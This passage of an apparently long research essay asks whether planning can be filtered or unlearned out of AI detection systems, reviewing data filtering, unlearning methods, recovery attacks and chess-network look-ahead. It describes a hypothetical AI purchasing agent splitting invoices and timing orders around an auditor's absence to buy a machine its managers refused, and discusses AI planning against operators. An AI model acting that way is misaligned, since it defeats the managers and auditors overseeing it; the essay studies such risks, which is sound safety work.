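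Deep Ignorance looks much sturdier mainly because O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with other safeguards, and it lasted more than ten times as long as the best of them. Maiwald and colleagues instead estimated what an attacker would pay, which was about $50 for a single fine-tuning run against a Deep Ignorance model. On that measure, the language model is no harder to restore than the protein model. O'Brien and colleagues themselves say that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and that anyone who can fine-tune for 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more.

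The larger difference is the source of the fine-tuning data. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, and Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding them. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models with documents from a project that had cost more than $200,000, a figure that also covers the test questions. They suggest that a lack of good data, rather than of computing power, may stop an attacker. Truly dangerous instructions might be even harder to collect.

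Planning has no such protection. Libraries are full of campaign histories and books on negotiation, and game servers hold millions of records of people outwitting one another. Anyone with access to an ordinary AI agent can also have it carry out long tasks and save the logs. Because planning is a more general skill, restoring it may take more training than restoring facts about viruses, but the training material would cost almost nothing.

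Maiwald and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter did not exclude, closed 63% of its original gap on viral mutations. An unfiltered model with the same extra training stayed well ahead. Even so, the operators of a filtered detector could restore part of what the filter removed without using the forbidden data.

Some of their findings are more favourable to filtering. Recovery took more resources as model size rose, and they think this could become a real obstacle for much larger models. When they filtered out only some viruses, the models did worse mainly on the virus families that had been removed, because the models had not learned to generalise from one family to another. Filtering works best on abilities that don't generalise, but planning is useful because it does. Learning to think ahead at chess does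 not automatically make someone a good general, but a model that has learned from thousands of kinds of plan may need very little practice with a new one.

### A filter on a frontier model

All these models are far smaller than the ones people use. The closest thing to a full-scale test is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training before it published the weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

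This was probably not a test of pretraining filters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differing mainly in later training. If so, the base had already been trained on any hacking material in its original data, and Moonshot could keep such material out of only the later stages.

In 2025, Anthropic scored every document in the training data for harmfulness, deleted the most harmful and trained new models from scratch. On a test of harmful knowledge, a medium-sized model scored 33.7% without the filtering and 30.8% with it. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering cut the model's above-chance score by about a third.

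Kimi's hacking score rose from 33% to 81% even though Moonshot had taken out the hacking material. Moonshot also gave the new model much more reinforcement learning than the old one, across hundreds of kinds of task. The most likely explanation is that practice at programming and other long technical tasks taught the model most of what it needed to break into software. Planning contributes to even more kinds of task than hacking does, so a developer who removed only the tasks that look like scheming should expect a similarly disappointing result.

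### What would a filter for planning remove?

Earlier researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filters can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not a general tendency such as rudeness, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. Planning is an ability rather than a tendency, but it also requires no special facts, and models seem to learn it from all kinds of text. If the hypothesis is right, filters should be bad at removing it.

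Training a model to predict human writing may teach it some look-ahead whatever the subject, because much of that writing is easier to predict if you can work out where it is going. A history book explains that an army crossed the river early because reinforcements were on their way to the enemy. A crime novel hides the murderer's preparations in the first chapter. A programmer defines a variable that isn't used until 200 lines later. The rhyming experiments of Ma and Rui show that look-ahead also helps with poetry, since a poet often has to choose the end of a line before the middle.

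*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024), the best-known study of which documents teach reasoning, estimated how strongly individual training documents influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents were largely different for each question. For simple mathematical problems, the influential documents usually did not contain the answer, but many showed how to solve that type of problem with formulas or code, and the same documents tended to help with many problems.

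A filter for facts can search for the facts themselves, but a filter for reasoning would have to recognise demonstrations of a method in documents on any subject. Planning is presumably more like mathematics than trivia in this respect, although the problems that Ruis and colleagues used took only a few steps and involved no opponent. An equivalent study of planning would be valuable because it might show that models learn to plan mostly from a manageable set of documents, perhaps games and military history, which would make filtering look far more promising.

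A blocklist would be of little use, because terms like "strategy" and "in order to" appear in recipes and tax guides, and a good account of a deception may contain neither. For abilities in general, Rathi and Radford suggest that developers try to measure how much each piece of data improves the unwanted ability, and delete whatever improves it most. They consider this better than their current classifier, which looks for text about medicine as a proxy for text that makes a model better at medicine. Their suggested method would avoid having to define planning by subject, but it would need a good test of planning and a reliable way to trace test results back to the training data. The documents that teach planning might also be the ones that teach reasoning in general, including the reasoning a detector needs.

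### If the filter caught 95%

A planning filter would have to be very accurate, because even a small miss rate would leave a lot of planning text in the data. Suppose that 5% of the 550 billion tokens in Deep Ignorance teach planning, and that a filter catches 95% of them. Both percentages are invented, and 95% is optimistic for something so hard to define. The filter would remove about 26.1 billion of the 27.5 billion planning tokens and miss about 1.4 billion.

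The remaining planning text would make up about 0.25% of the training data, about the same share as each sensitive subject in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-weight experiment. Models trained without a subject scored 0.53 on average, compared with 1 for the model trained on everything, so that small share of the data was worth nearly half of an ordinary model's training on the subject. The remaining 1.4 billion tokens of planning text are also more than four times the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks, although text scattered through pretraining may teach less than the same text would if it were concentrated.

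The filter would also delete a lot of other text. Shilov and colleagues report that the biology classifier in Deep Ignorance had a precision of 44% when it caught nearly all the text it was meant to catch, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. At that precision, the planning filter would remove 59 billion tokens, or 11% of the data, including 33 billion unrelated to planning.

Gradient masking might reduce the effect of planning text that the filter missed. In the largest model that Shilov and colleagues used to measure leakage, the part of the network they kept learned at most 2% as much from unlabelled Spanish text as it ordinarily would. At that rate, 1.4 billion missed tokens would have the effect of about 27 million. This assumes that training would confine planning to the reserved units as well as it confined Spanish.

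The 5% is the least certain figure. If half of all text teaches some planning, a filter with the same success rate would miss almost 14 billion tokens and delete at least 261 billion. A model trained on the remaining text might be worse at planning mainly because it was less capable overall.

### Leaving out only the agents

A narrower filter would remove agent transcripts, which are logs of an AI system pursuing a goal by calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to try next. These logs have a distinctive format, so a blocklist and a classifier might find them about as reliably as they find virology text. Developers can leave out agentic reinforcement learning, meaning practice on long tasks, without a filter, because they build or buy the tasks themselves.

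This would target long-horizon agency more than strategic planning. The model would have read about many plans but never practiced carrying one out, noticing that it had failed and changing course. Kimi K3.1 Pro gives some reason to think that practice matters, since its hacking score rose so much after more reinforcement learning on what seems to be the same base model. Nobody has published the reverse experiment, which would give a large model no agentic training and measure how much planning is left.

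Filtering out only some of the planning data would probably fail. The Kimi result suggests that long tasks in one field build skills that work in another, so developers would have to leave out long coding and research tasks as well as anything that resembles plotting. That would be impractical for a company selling a general assistant. It could work for a detection system that reads evidence and writes a report, although the system might be worse at following a lead through hundreds of files.

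The web now also contains many agent transcripts, and a format-based filter would miss articles that discuss them. Developers could exclude everything written since agents became common, but the detector's training data would then not cover recent threats. Developers would also have to filter all later fine-tuning data, including the outputs of any teacher model.

A model without agentic training could still describe a plan when asked, because it would have read many plans. A scaffold could then carry the plan out. Such a system would probably be clumsy, but its operators could fix that by fine-tuning it on logs from a better agent. Leaving out agentic data is therefore a reasonable way to avoid building long-horizon agency by default, but it offers little protection against someone who wants to add it.

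### A detector that has never read about a scheme

If a planning filter worked, the detector would have to recognise a secret weapons programme without having been trained on any account of how people have run one.

Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest that a planless detector could do part of this. They tested whether a simple classifier, reading the internal activity of their filtered models, could tell medical tokens from other tokens. It did almost as well as with an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. They think a filtered model can tell the kinds of text it was trained on from the kinds it wasn't. But the classifier did poorly with the filtered models when it had to tell neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a planless detector might notice that a set of purchases looks strange but be unable to tell whether the buyer is building a weapon, evading tax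 or organising a surprise product launch, so it would raise a lot of false alarms.

Developers could use loss masking to let the detector read about schemes without training it to produce them. The model sees the marked text as context and learns to predict only what comes after it. For example, a developer could mask the account of a fraud and train the model on the investigator's verdict. But Rathi and Radford warn that a model may still form useful internal representations of masked text. A detector needs those representations, and they might also be most of what a model needs to plan. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing loss masking took about a quarter as many tokens of fine-tuning as undoing removal of the text.

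Developers could instead supply the knowledge only when the detector needs it. The models in Deep Ignorance could use a passage they had never trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive material for trusted users. A detector could look up descriptions of known schemes in the same way, but like the early plan-recognition programs, it would miss any scheme that nobody had written down.

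With GRAM, developers could train one model with a planning module and run two versions of it. The version with the module on would stay in a secure laboratory, where it would invent schemes and explain how to spot them. The version that monitors the world would run with the module off. If planning can't be confined to a module, both versions will be able to plan.

The simplest way to teach a filtered detector about schemes is to fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples, which would contain detailed accounts of plans. This would affect the detector's weights in much the same way as an attack. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by training them on the text that the filter had removed.

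## Can planning be unlearned after training?

Planning probably can't be unlearned with current methods. They could make a model stop producing plans, but most seem to hide an ability rather than delete it, and fine-tuning or a well-chosen prompt can often bring it back. Removing planning from a detection system is also difficult because the system must still understand the same schemes it should be unable to devise.

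### What the methods do to a model

Most unlearning methods adjust the weights to make one number as small as possible. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write it as

F + γR

F is small when the model does badly on the forget set, R is small when it still does well on the retain set, and γ sets the weight of R relative to F. The methods differ mainly in their choice of F.

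Gradient difference is the simplest method. Ordinary training lowers a model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that comes next. Gradient difference keeps lowering the loss on the retain set but raises it on the forget set, so F is the forget-set loss with a minus sign. This F has no minimum, because the model can always get worse at predicting the forget set, and if training goes on too long the damage spreads to everything else.

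Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Shi and Wang tried on household chores, reduces this risk. For a forbidden text y, its F is

(2/β) log(1 + (p(y)/p₀(y))^β)

where p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave to y, p(y) is the current probability, and β is a constant. Once p has fallen far below p₀, F is almost zero and training has little reason to push further.

Maximum entropy gives the model a definite target on the forget set, which is to treat every possible next token as equally likely. F is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that uniform distribution and the model's prediction, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two are identical. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would end up giving each token a probability of 1 in 100,000, whatever the text was about.

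Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its output:

F = ‖M(x) − c·u‖², averaged over texts x in the forget set

R = ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖², averaged over texts x in the retain set

M(x) is the activity of one intermediate layer when the model reads x, and M₀(x) is the activity of that layer in the original model. The vector u points in a random direction and c sets its length. After RMU has removed knowledge of virology, a question about viruses should produce activity close to noise in that layer, so the later layers receive little usable information.

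### Facts and skills

Unlearning is easiest to define for facts, because a developer can list them and check whether the model still knows them. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) considers privacy the most viable use for this reason. The paper is much more doubtful about changing a model's values, because they emerge from everything the model knows and removing particular pieces of knowledge cannot reliably alter them. Planning seems hard to unlearn for the same reason.

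Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful about unlearning skills in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). He points out that most skills depend on information. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and current models need to have seen certain patterns before they can write recursive functions, so a developer could remove the syntax and the patterns. This could work for a skill whose ingredients are necessary for it and useless for most other things. Python syntax fits that description fairly well. The ingredients of planning do not seem to, because they are predicting what an action will lead to and judging which outcome is better, and a detector seems to need at least one of these for most of what it does.

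Li and colleagues made the most direct attempt on skills. Both of their methods leave the weights alone and act while the model runs.

The first, Neuron Adjust, begins by running the model on examples of a skill to forget and a skill to keep, such as Python problems and school mathematics. It records the range of values that each neuron takes in each case, and picks out the neurons that differ most (at most 3% of them in the mathematics and coding experiments). When the model later runs, Neuron Adjust checks whether each of these neurons has a value more typical of Python or of mathematics. If Python is more likely, it usually replaces the value v with

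μ_keep − σ_keep · (v − μ_forget)/σ_forget

where μ and σ are the neuron's average and standard deviation for each skill. A value two standard deviations above the Python average thus becomes one that is two standard deviations below the mathematics average. The idea is to leave the neuron usable for mathematics, since Li and colleagues found neurons that responded both to programming keywords and to numbers.

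Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe such neurons differently in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron may respond to many unrelated inputs but contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" both when the subject is the Gospel writer and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. If planning works like this, a neuron that contributes "they will object" may do so for both an embezzler and a detective, and disabling it for only one of them would be difficult.

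The second method, Key Space Detection, treats the values of all the neurons in a layer as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Questions that require the same skill produce points that lie close together, so the method draws a box around the points for the unwanted skill. In the last layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B, a box that extended 15 standard deviations from the average contained nearly all the mathematics questions, and it could be widened to 20 before it included any Python questions. When the model's activity falls inside the box, the system stops and prints "Your query is not valid."

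In most of the tests, Key Space Detection cut performance on the target skill by more than 80% and performance on other skills and general knowledge by less than 10%. These are excellent results for a filter, but the model's underlying mathematical ability is unchanged. Anyone who runs the model without the check, or finds a wording that the check misses, can still use that ability.

The check would also be less reliable for planning. A mathematics question is easy to recognise, but a detector might plan while summarising the day's logs on request. Key Space Detection repeats its check as the model writes, so it could in principle catch this, but only if the model's activity when it plans while reading logs were clearly separate from its activity when it only reads them.

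### What happens to models that reason

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They are the closest thing to a planner on which researchers have tested the standard unlearning methods in any detail, and the methods have worked poorly.

Wang and colleagues applied RMU and NPO to DeepSeek's reasoning models. They tried to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as bioweapons and hacking. RMU lowered the models' scores, but when the researchers had another model grade the written reasoning, 19.7% of it still helped answer the question, for example by supplying a relevant fact, ruling out a wrong option or arguing for the right one. Forcing the model to skip its reasoning did not reliably fix this, and neither did discouraging words like "wait", which often introduce second thoughts.

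NPO did much more damage, reducing accuracy to zero on two difficult mathematics tests, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions.

NPO probably damaged something more basic than reasoning, such as the ability to write hundreds of coherent sentences in a row, because this forget set was about hazardous knowledge, which has almost nothing to do with competition mathematics. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning is too entangled with other abilities for any part of it to be removed. NPO's effects also vary a lot between experiments, since Shi and Wang's agent kept nearly all its skill at the chores outside the forget set.

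Long chains of reasoning break easily. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If it never corrects a mistake, it solves the problem about 61% of the time. If unlearning reduces its accuracy to 90% per step, it succeeds about 0.5% of the time. Plans also consist of many dependent steps, so crude damage to a model might well end its long-horizon agency before it affected short answers. Unfortunately, the same damage would also stop a detector from following evidence through 50 documents.

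Wang and colleagues developed R²MU, a variant of RMU, to avoid both problems. It scrambles the model's activity while the model reasons about the forbidden subject, and protects reasoning in general by also training on worked mathematics solutions. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) tested R²MU on a different task, making a model forget invented authors. The model's reasoning collapsed on at least 95% of the questions about those authors, typically into endless repetition with no answer. That might be tolerable in a chatbot when someone asks a forbidden question about viruses, but a detector that broke down whenever it read about a scheme would be useless.

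REDaCT, Maccoby and Wang's alternative, prevented collapse completely in their tests. A small classifier reads the model's reasoning one sentence at a time. When a sentence reveals something from the forget set, the system deletes that sentence and everything after it, inserts a vector trained to steer the model towards "I don't know", and lets the model continue. The final answers revealed nothing from the forget set, and the reasoning revealed almost nothing. Maccoby and Wang describe this as mitigation rather than deletion, because the weights never change. It also works only on what the model writes down, and the rhyming experiments show that a model can look ahead without writing anything down.

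*Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trade-off between leaking unlearned information and damaging reasoning, this time in reasoning models that also process images. Its proposed method compares the model's activity when it solves a problem step by step with its activity when it answers directly. The difference shows which directions in the activity correspond to reasoning, and the method avoids changing the model along them. Working out a plan is a kind of step-by-step reasoning, so the protected directions would probably include most of what a developer wanted to remove.

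A fairly cheap experiment could measure how entangled planning is with general reasoning, which none of the above does. A researcher would use unlearning to remove planning from one copy of a model and an unrelated subject, such as cooking, from another, until each copy had lost the same proportion of its target ability. The researcher would then test both copies on reasoning that involves no planning, such as checking proofs. If the first copy did much worse than the second, that would be good evidence of entanglement. If both did equally badly, the unlearning method would be the cause.

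### Hidden or gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced a test of whether unlearning removes information from a model. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of historical events, and unlearned all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. If unlearning had removed the facts, relearning the date of one battle should not have helped with the date of an unrelated treaty. But for facts learned in pretraining, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy after every method they tried that had preserved its other abilities. These methods included RMU and gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the facts to be forgotten.

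The results differed for one set of facts, invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught a model by fine-tuning. Once they had corrected an error in that dataset, they could not recover the birthdays after unlearning. Facts that a model learns late may be easier to remove than facts it learned in pretraining. A model presumably learns much of its planning in pretraining, so experiments on invented facts may overstate how easily planning can be removed.

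Even so, unlearning methods did poorly in a recent stress test on invented facts. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on the biographies of 200 fictional authors and compared six ways of making it forget some of them. They presented the results in a November 2026 post for Microsoft Research, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* The two methods that only change the prompt failed on ordinary questions as the number of authors grew. The researchers attacked the other four, which included NPO and RMU, with questions about two forgotten authors.

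A second model wrote the attacks and revised any that failed. They included claims of authority, requests to play a role, and the beginnings of sentences for the target model to complete. On average they succeeded 72.8% of the time against NPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% against a model that had unlearned nothing. They succeeded 74.7% of the time against SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, even though it had scored 0.999 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely a model resembles one that never saw the forgotten authors.

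These figures probably overstate what the model remembered. Another AI judged the answers and counted an attack as successful if it scored above 0.2 for leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person checked ten of the verdicts and found three wrong, including two where the judge had accepted a plausible but incorrect answer. In the example that Gupta and colleagues give, the model says that an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, but a model that had never heard of him might have guessed that from his name. The test also used only 40 questions. It is still good evidence that a high score on ordinary questions doesn't show much about whether a model has forgotten something.

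Other methods seem to hold up better when the prompts change. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that its model scored 27.23% on the hacking questions in WMDP after unlearning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Role-play and similar tricks raised the score only to 29.54%. But a model can score poorly on multiple-choice questions even when it retains the knowledge they test.

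Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for knowledge of this kind in models that other researchers had already put through unlearning, and concluded that most of the methods had hidden it. According to 新智元's Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking them to choose a letter from A to D. In this test, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the hacking questions they had been able to answer before unlearning.

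The hiding took two forms. In the models that did best on the conventional test, text about hacking set off a disturbance that scrambled the rest of the computation. In two such cases, removing a single direction from the model's activity raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO or one of two related methods, the answer seemed to form about halfway through the network and disappear near the output. For some models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their original state restored some of the answers.

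Keeping knowledge out of a model during training works better than removing it afterward. The models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood far more fine-tuning than models with safeguards added later, and Anthropic (2025) reports that gradient masking takes seven times as much retraining to undo as traditional unlearning. A fresh network trained to imitate an unlearned one may also fail to pick up some of the ability still hidden in the original.

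Deeb and Roger's test is harder to interpret when applied to planning. Learning one date doesn't help a model work out another, but practice at some plans should make a model better at others, even if it had no planning ability to begin with. If an unlearned model improved quickly, researchers would have to compare its improvement with that of a model that had never been able to plan. Only then could they conclude that the ability had just been hidden.

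### One transcript in both sets

To make a model unlearn planning, a developer needs a forget set. Suppose it includes a transcript in which a laboratory's AI purchasing agent tries to get a machine that its managers have refused to buy. The agent orders the parts on four invoices, each just below the amount that needs a signature. It waits nine days between orders so that no weekly report shows two of them, and schedules the last one for a week when the auditor is on holiday.

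A detector should be able to recognise a transcript in which someone splits a purchase to avoid review, but not to produce one. The transcript therefore belongs in the forget set, and also in the retain set, where it is followed by the correct verdict.

Under RMU the two demands contradict each other directly, because the method acts on the model's activity as it reads a text. The forget set pulls M(x) towards the random vector c·u, and the retain set pulls it towards the original M₀(x). If the same transcript appears equally often in both, the total is smallest at

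M(x) = (c·u + γM₀(x)) / (1 + γ)

With γ = 1, this is halfway between noise and understanding, which suits neither purpose. Training can avoid the contradiction if an instruction before the transcript identifies the task. The model could then learn to scramble its activity unless it is told to do detection. But that instruction would amount to a password, and anyone who put it before a request for a plan might get the plan.

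Gradient difference is less contradictory, since it can raise the loss on the transcript itself and lower the loss on the verdict. The trouble comes from weights that serve both. Let a be the gradient of the loss for writing the scheme, which says how much that loss changes with each weight, and let b be the gradient of the loss for recognising it. One training step of size η moves the weights by η(a − γb). For a small step, the two losses change by about

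writing: η(|a|² − γ a·b)

recognising: η(a·b − γ|b|²)

Unlearning should raise the model's loss on writing scheming plans without raising its loss on recognizing them. Suppose a and b are the gradients of these two losses, and each small training step changes the weights by η(a − γb), where γ sets how strongly training protects recognition. If the two skills used unrelated weights, a·b would be zero and they would not conflict. If they share weights, a·b is probably positive, and every step that makes the model worse at writing such plans also makes it worse at recognizing them unless γ is at least a·b/|b|². At that value, recognition stays the same and the writing loss rises by only η|a|²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Unlearning then runs at 19% of its unobstructed speed if ρ is 0.9, and at 2% if ρ is 0.99.

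If training must preserve the model's ability to recognize schemes, it can change only what the model uses to write schemes but not to understand them. Much of that is probably in the last layers, where the model turns a finished thought into words. The trained model would probably still work out the plan but fail to write it, much like the models in which the answer to a hacking question formed halfway through the layers and disappeared near the output. A little fine-tuning would probably enable the model to write such plans again.

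Some newer methods try to separate the two gradients. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang look for patterns in the model's activity and gradients that are common to many texts, and remove them before calculating each update. The update then affects only what is specific to the forgotten facts. Null-space methods similarly confine the changes to directions that have little effect on the retain set. Both approaches suit facts about viruses, which have plenty of specific content. In a scheme, the specific content is invoices and auditors, while the planning is common to other texts. These methods might therefore remove the purchasing fraud but preserve the planning ability that produced it.

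A developer could also try to remove what planning depends on. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can work it out again from knowing their parents. Their method finds the chains of facts that lead back to the forgotten one, then removes the set of facts that breaks every chain with the least loss. If someone could map planning in the same way, most of the chains would presumably run through forecasting what people will do. Removing that ability would stop the planning, but the detector could no longer predict where a series of odd purchases was heading.

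The remaining option is to settle for a simpler detector by limiting the retain set to short labels, such as "split purchase", with no explanations or predictions. Training on it would then do less to preserve the reasoning behind the scheme, and the two gradients might have less in common. The model would become more like an ordinary classifier, able to spot split purchases but likely to miss a trick that had no label.

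Unlearning might be more useful for removing the facts that a scheme needs. Roger suggests removing knowledge of virology, known types of software flaw, and most facts about the AI's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory. Roger makes exceptions for AIs that work on cybersecurity or on problems such as deceptive AI, and detection systems would often fall under these exceptions. But a system that screens DNA orders does not need information about who reviews its alerts or how its operators could shut it down. Removing that information would make it harder for the system to plan against its operators, even with its general planning ability intact. The protection would weaken as the system became more capable, because Roger expects a radically superintelligent AI to rediscover whatever its developers had removed. A detector that monitored its own company's network could read most of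 the removed facts in the logs.

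## Does training from scratch on one narrow task avoid planning?

A network trained from scratch on one narrow task can still learn to plan within that task. Networks that play chess or solve box-pushing puzzles have learned to look ahead, although nobody built a planner into them. Narrow training does prevent a network from planning about anything else, since a chess network has no way to represent a server or a security guard. This protection would be strong for a detector that reads only DNA sequences. It might be weak for a detector of concealed schemes, because that detector would need very broad training data.

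### Switching off the search

Game-playing systems often keep much of their planning in a separate program. Google DeepMind (2017) trained AlphaGo Zero to play Go by having it play against itself, starting from random moves. Given a board position, its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search program uses those estimates to explore possible continuations before the system chooses a move.

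With search on, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, which *Truth from Zero* (2017) puts more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Without search, the network was rated 3,055. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent, so the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the complete system.

Chess networks depend less on search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source engine. Search raised AlphaZero's rating from 1,777 to 2,470 and Leela's from 2,292 to 2,858, so Leela without search was only 178 points below AlphaZero with search.

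The developers of a guardian could copy this design and leave out the search, but anyone who had the network could write the search program again. The network may also have learned to do some planning itself, because it was trained to predict which moves the search would prefer, and one way to predict that is to look ahead.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network with 270 million weights that never searches. They downloaded 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading engine that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To choose a move, a simple program uses the network to score each legal option and plays the one with the highest score.

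This was enough for the network to reach a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was 2,299, although ratings from different groups of opponents aren't directly comparable. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, which required finding every move of the solution. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data.

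In the title, "amortized planning" means that Stockfish does the compute-intensive search in advance and the network learns to approximate the result. A high rating doesn't show how the network approximates Stockfish's result. It might recognise thousands of patterns that usually go with a good move, or it might work through the next few moves internally.

### Look-ahead inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the part of Leela that chooses moves looks ahead when the search is switched off. This 15-layer network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it computes about a particular square. The team used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because a player can solve many easy positions without looking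 ahead.

In one of these puzzles, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move.

The researchers first trained a probe, a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's internal activity. It predicted where the third move would land while Leela was still choosing the first. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for one trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. This shows that the information was present in the trained network, but not that Leela used it.

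Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researchers ran Leela on a puzzle and then on a slightly altered version of the board. The alteration strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They copied the activity for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run, then let the original run continue. If the winning move became much less likely, Leela had relied on the information at that square. For the square where the third move would land, the average effect in layer 10 was large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

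Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what it loses. Jenner and colleagues used it on attention heads, which move information between squares. One head often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first, where the network needed it to choose its move. The researchers set the number that controlled this link to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this did at least as much damage as lowering the winning move's probability from 50% to 18%. Switching off the head's other 4,095 links together did much less damage.

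Other heads follow the movements of one type of piece, such as the knight. When the third move was a knight move, the researchers blocked the knight heads from carrying information out of the square where the knight would land, and they did the same for bishops and rooks. This did the same amount of damage in 60% of the puzzles they tested. The network seems to have used these heads to compute what the piece would do after it landed.

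Together the three methods provide strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in difficult positions. They don't show that it does so in ordinary ones. They also follow only one line of play, so they don't show whether it compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues also suspect that chess favours look-ahead more than most tasks do.

### How far Leela looks, and when it ignores the answer

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined, among other things, whether Leela compares alternative lines of play. Cruz used 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela rated about equally. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if it was comparing where the two lines led. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, the player's own fourth, but the signal there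 was weak.

Cruz says these results cannot settle whether Leela is really planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The difference would matter a great deal in unfamiliar situations, where learned patterns might fail. It matters less in familiar ones, because a network that reliably picks moves for their later effects is equally hard to outplay either way.

The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered most in puzzles where a checkmate was coming, while another mattered more when it wasn't. So a developer could not remove look-ahead from Leela by deleting one head.

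Leela also sometimes finds the right move and then plays a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed each layer's activity straight into the network's final stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favoured the solution and the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

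Probing, patching and ablation showed that look-ahead was still working in these positions. But the last layers had shifted towards safe play, and 87.3% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from caution, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Running the full engine with enough search also recovered solutions.

A test that only watches a narrow detector's outputs could therefore miss plans computed in its middle layers. A small change to the detector's internal activity, or an added search program, might bring those plans out. However, nobody has shown this effect in a detector. Caution in chess is only a habit of play, and Leela's training strongly favored planning.

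Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture so far in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They approximated each part of a newer Leela network with a set of simpler features, many of which have a recognisable meaning such as "the opponent's rook covers this square", and traced which features influenced each candidate move. When they compared the 100 most influential features for each of Leela's top two moves, on average only 7% of the combined set appeared in both.

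In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher. When Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but suppressing the feature that registered it had almost the same effect. They trace the mistake to features that made Leela give too much weight to defense.

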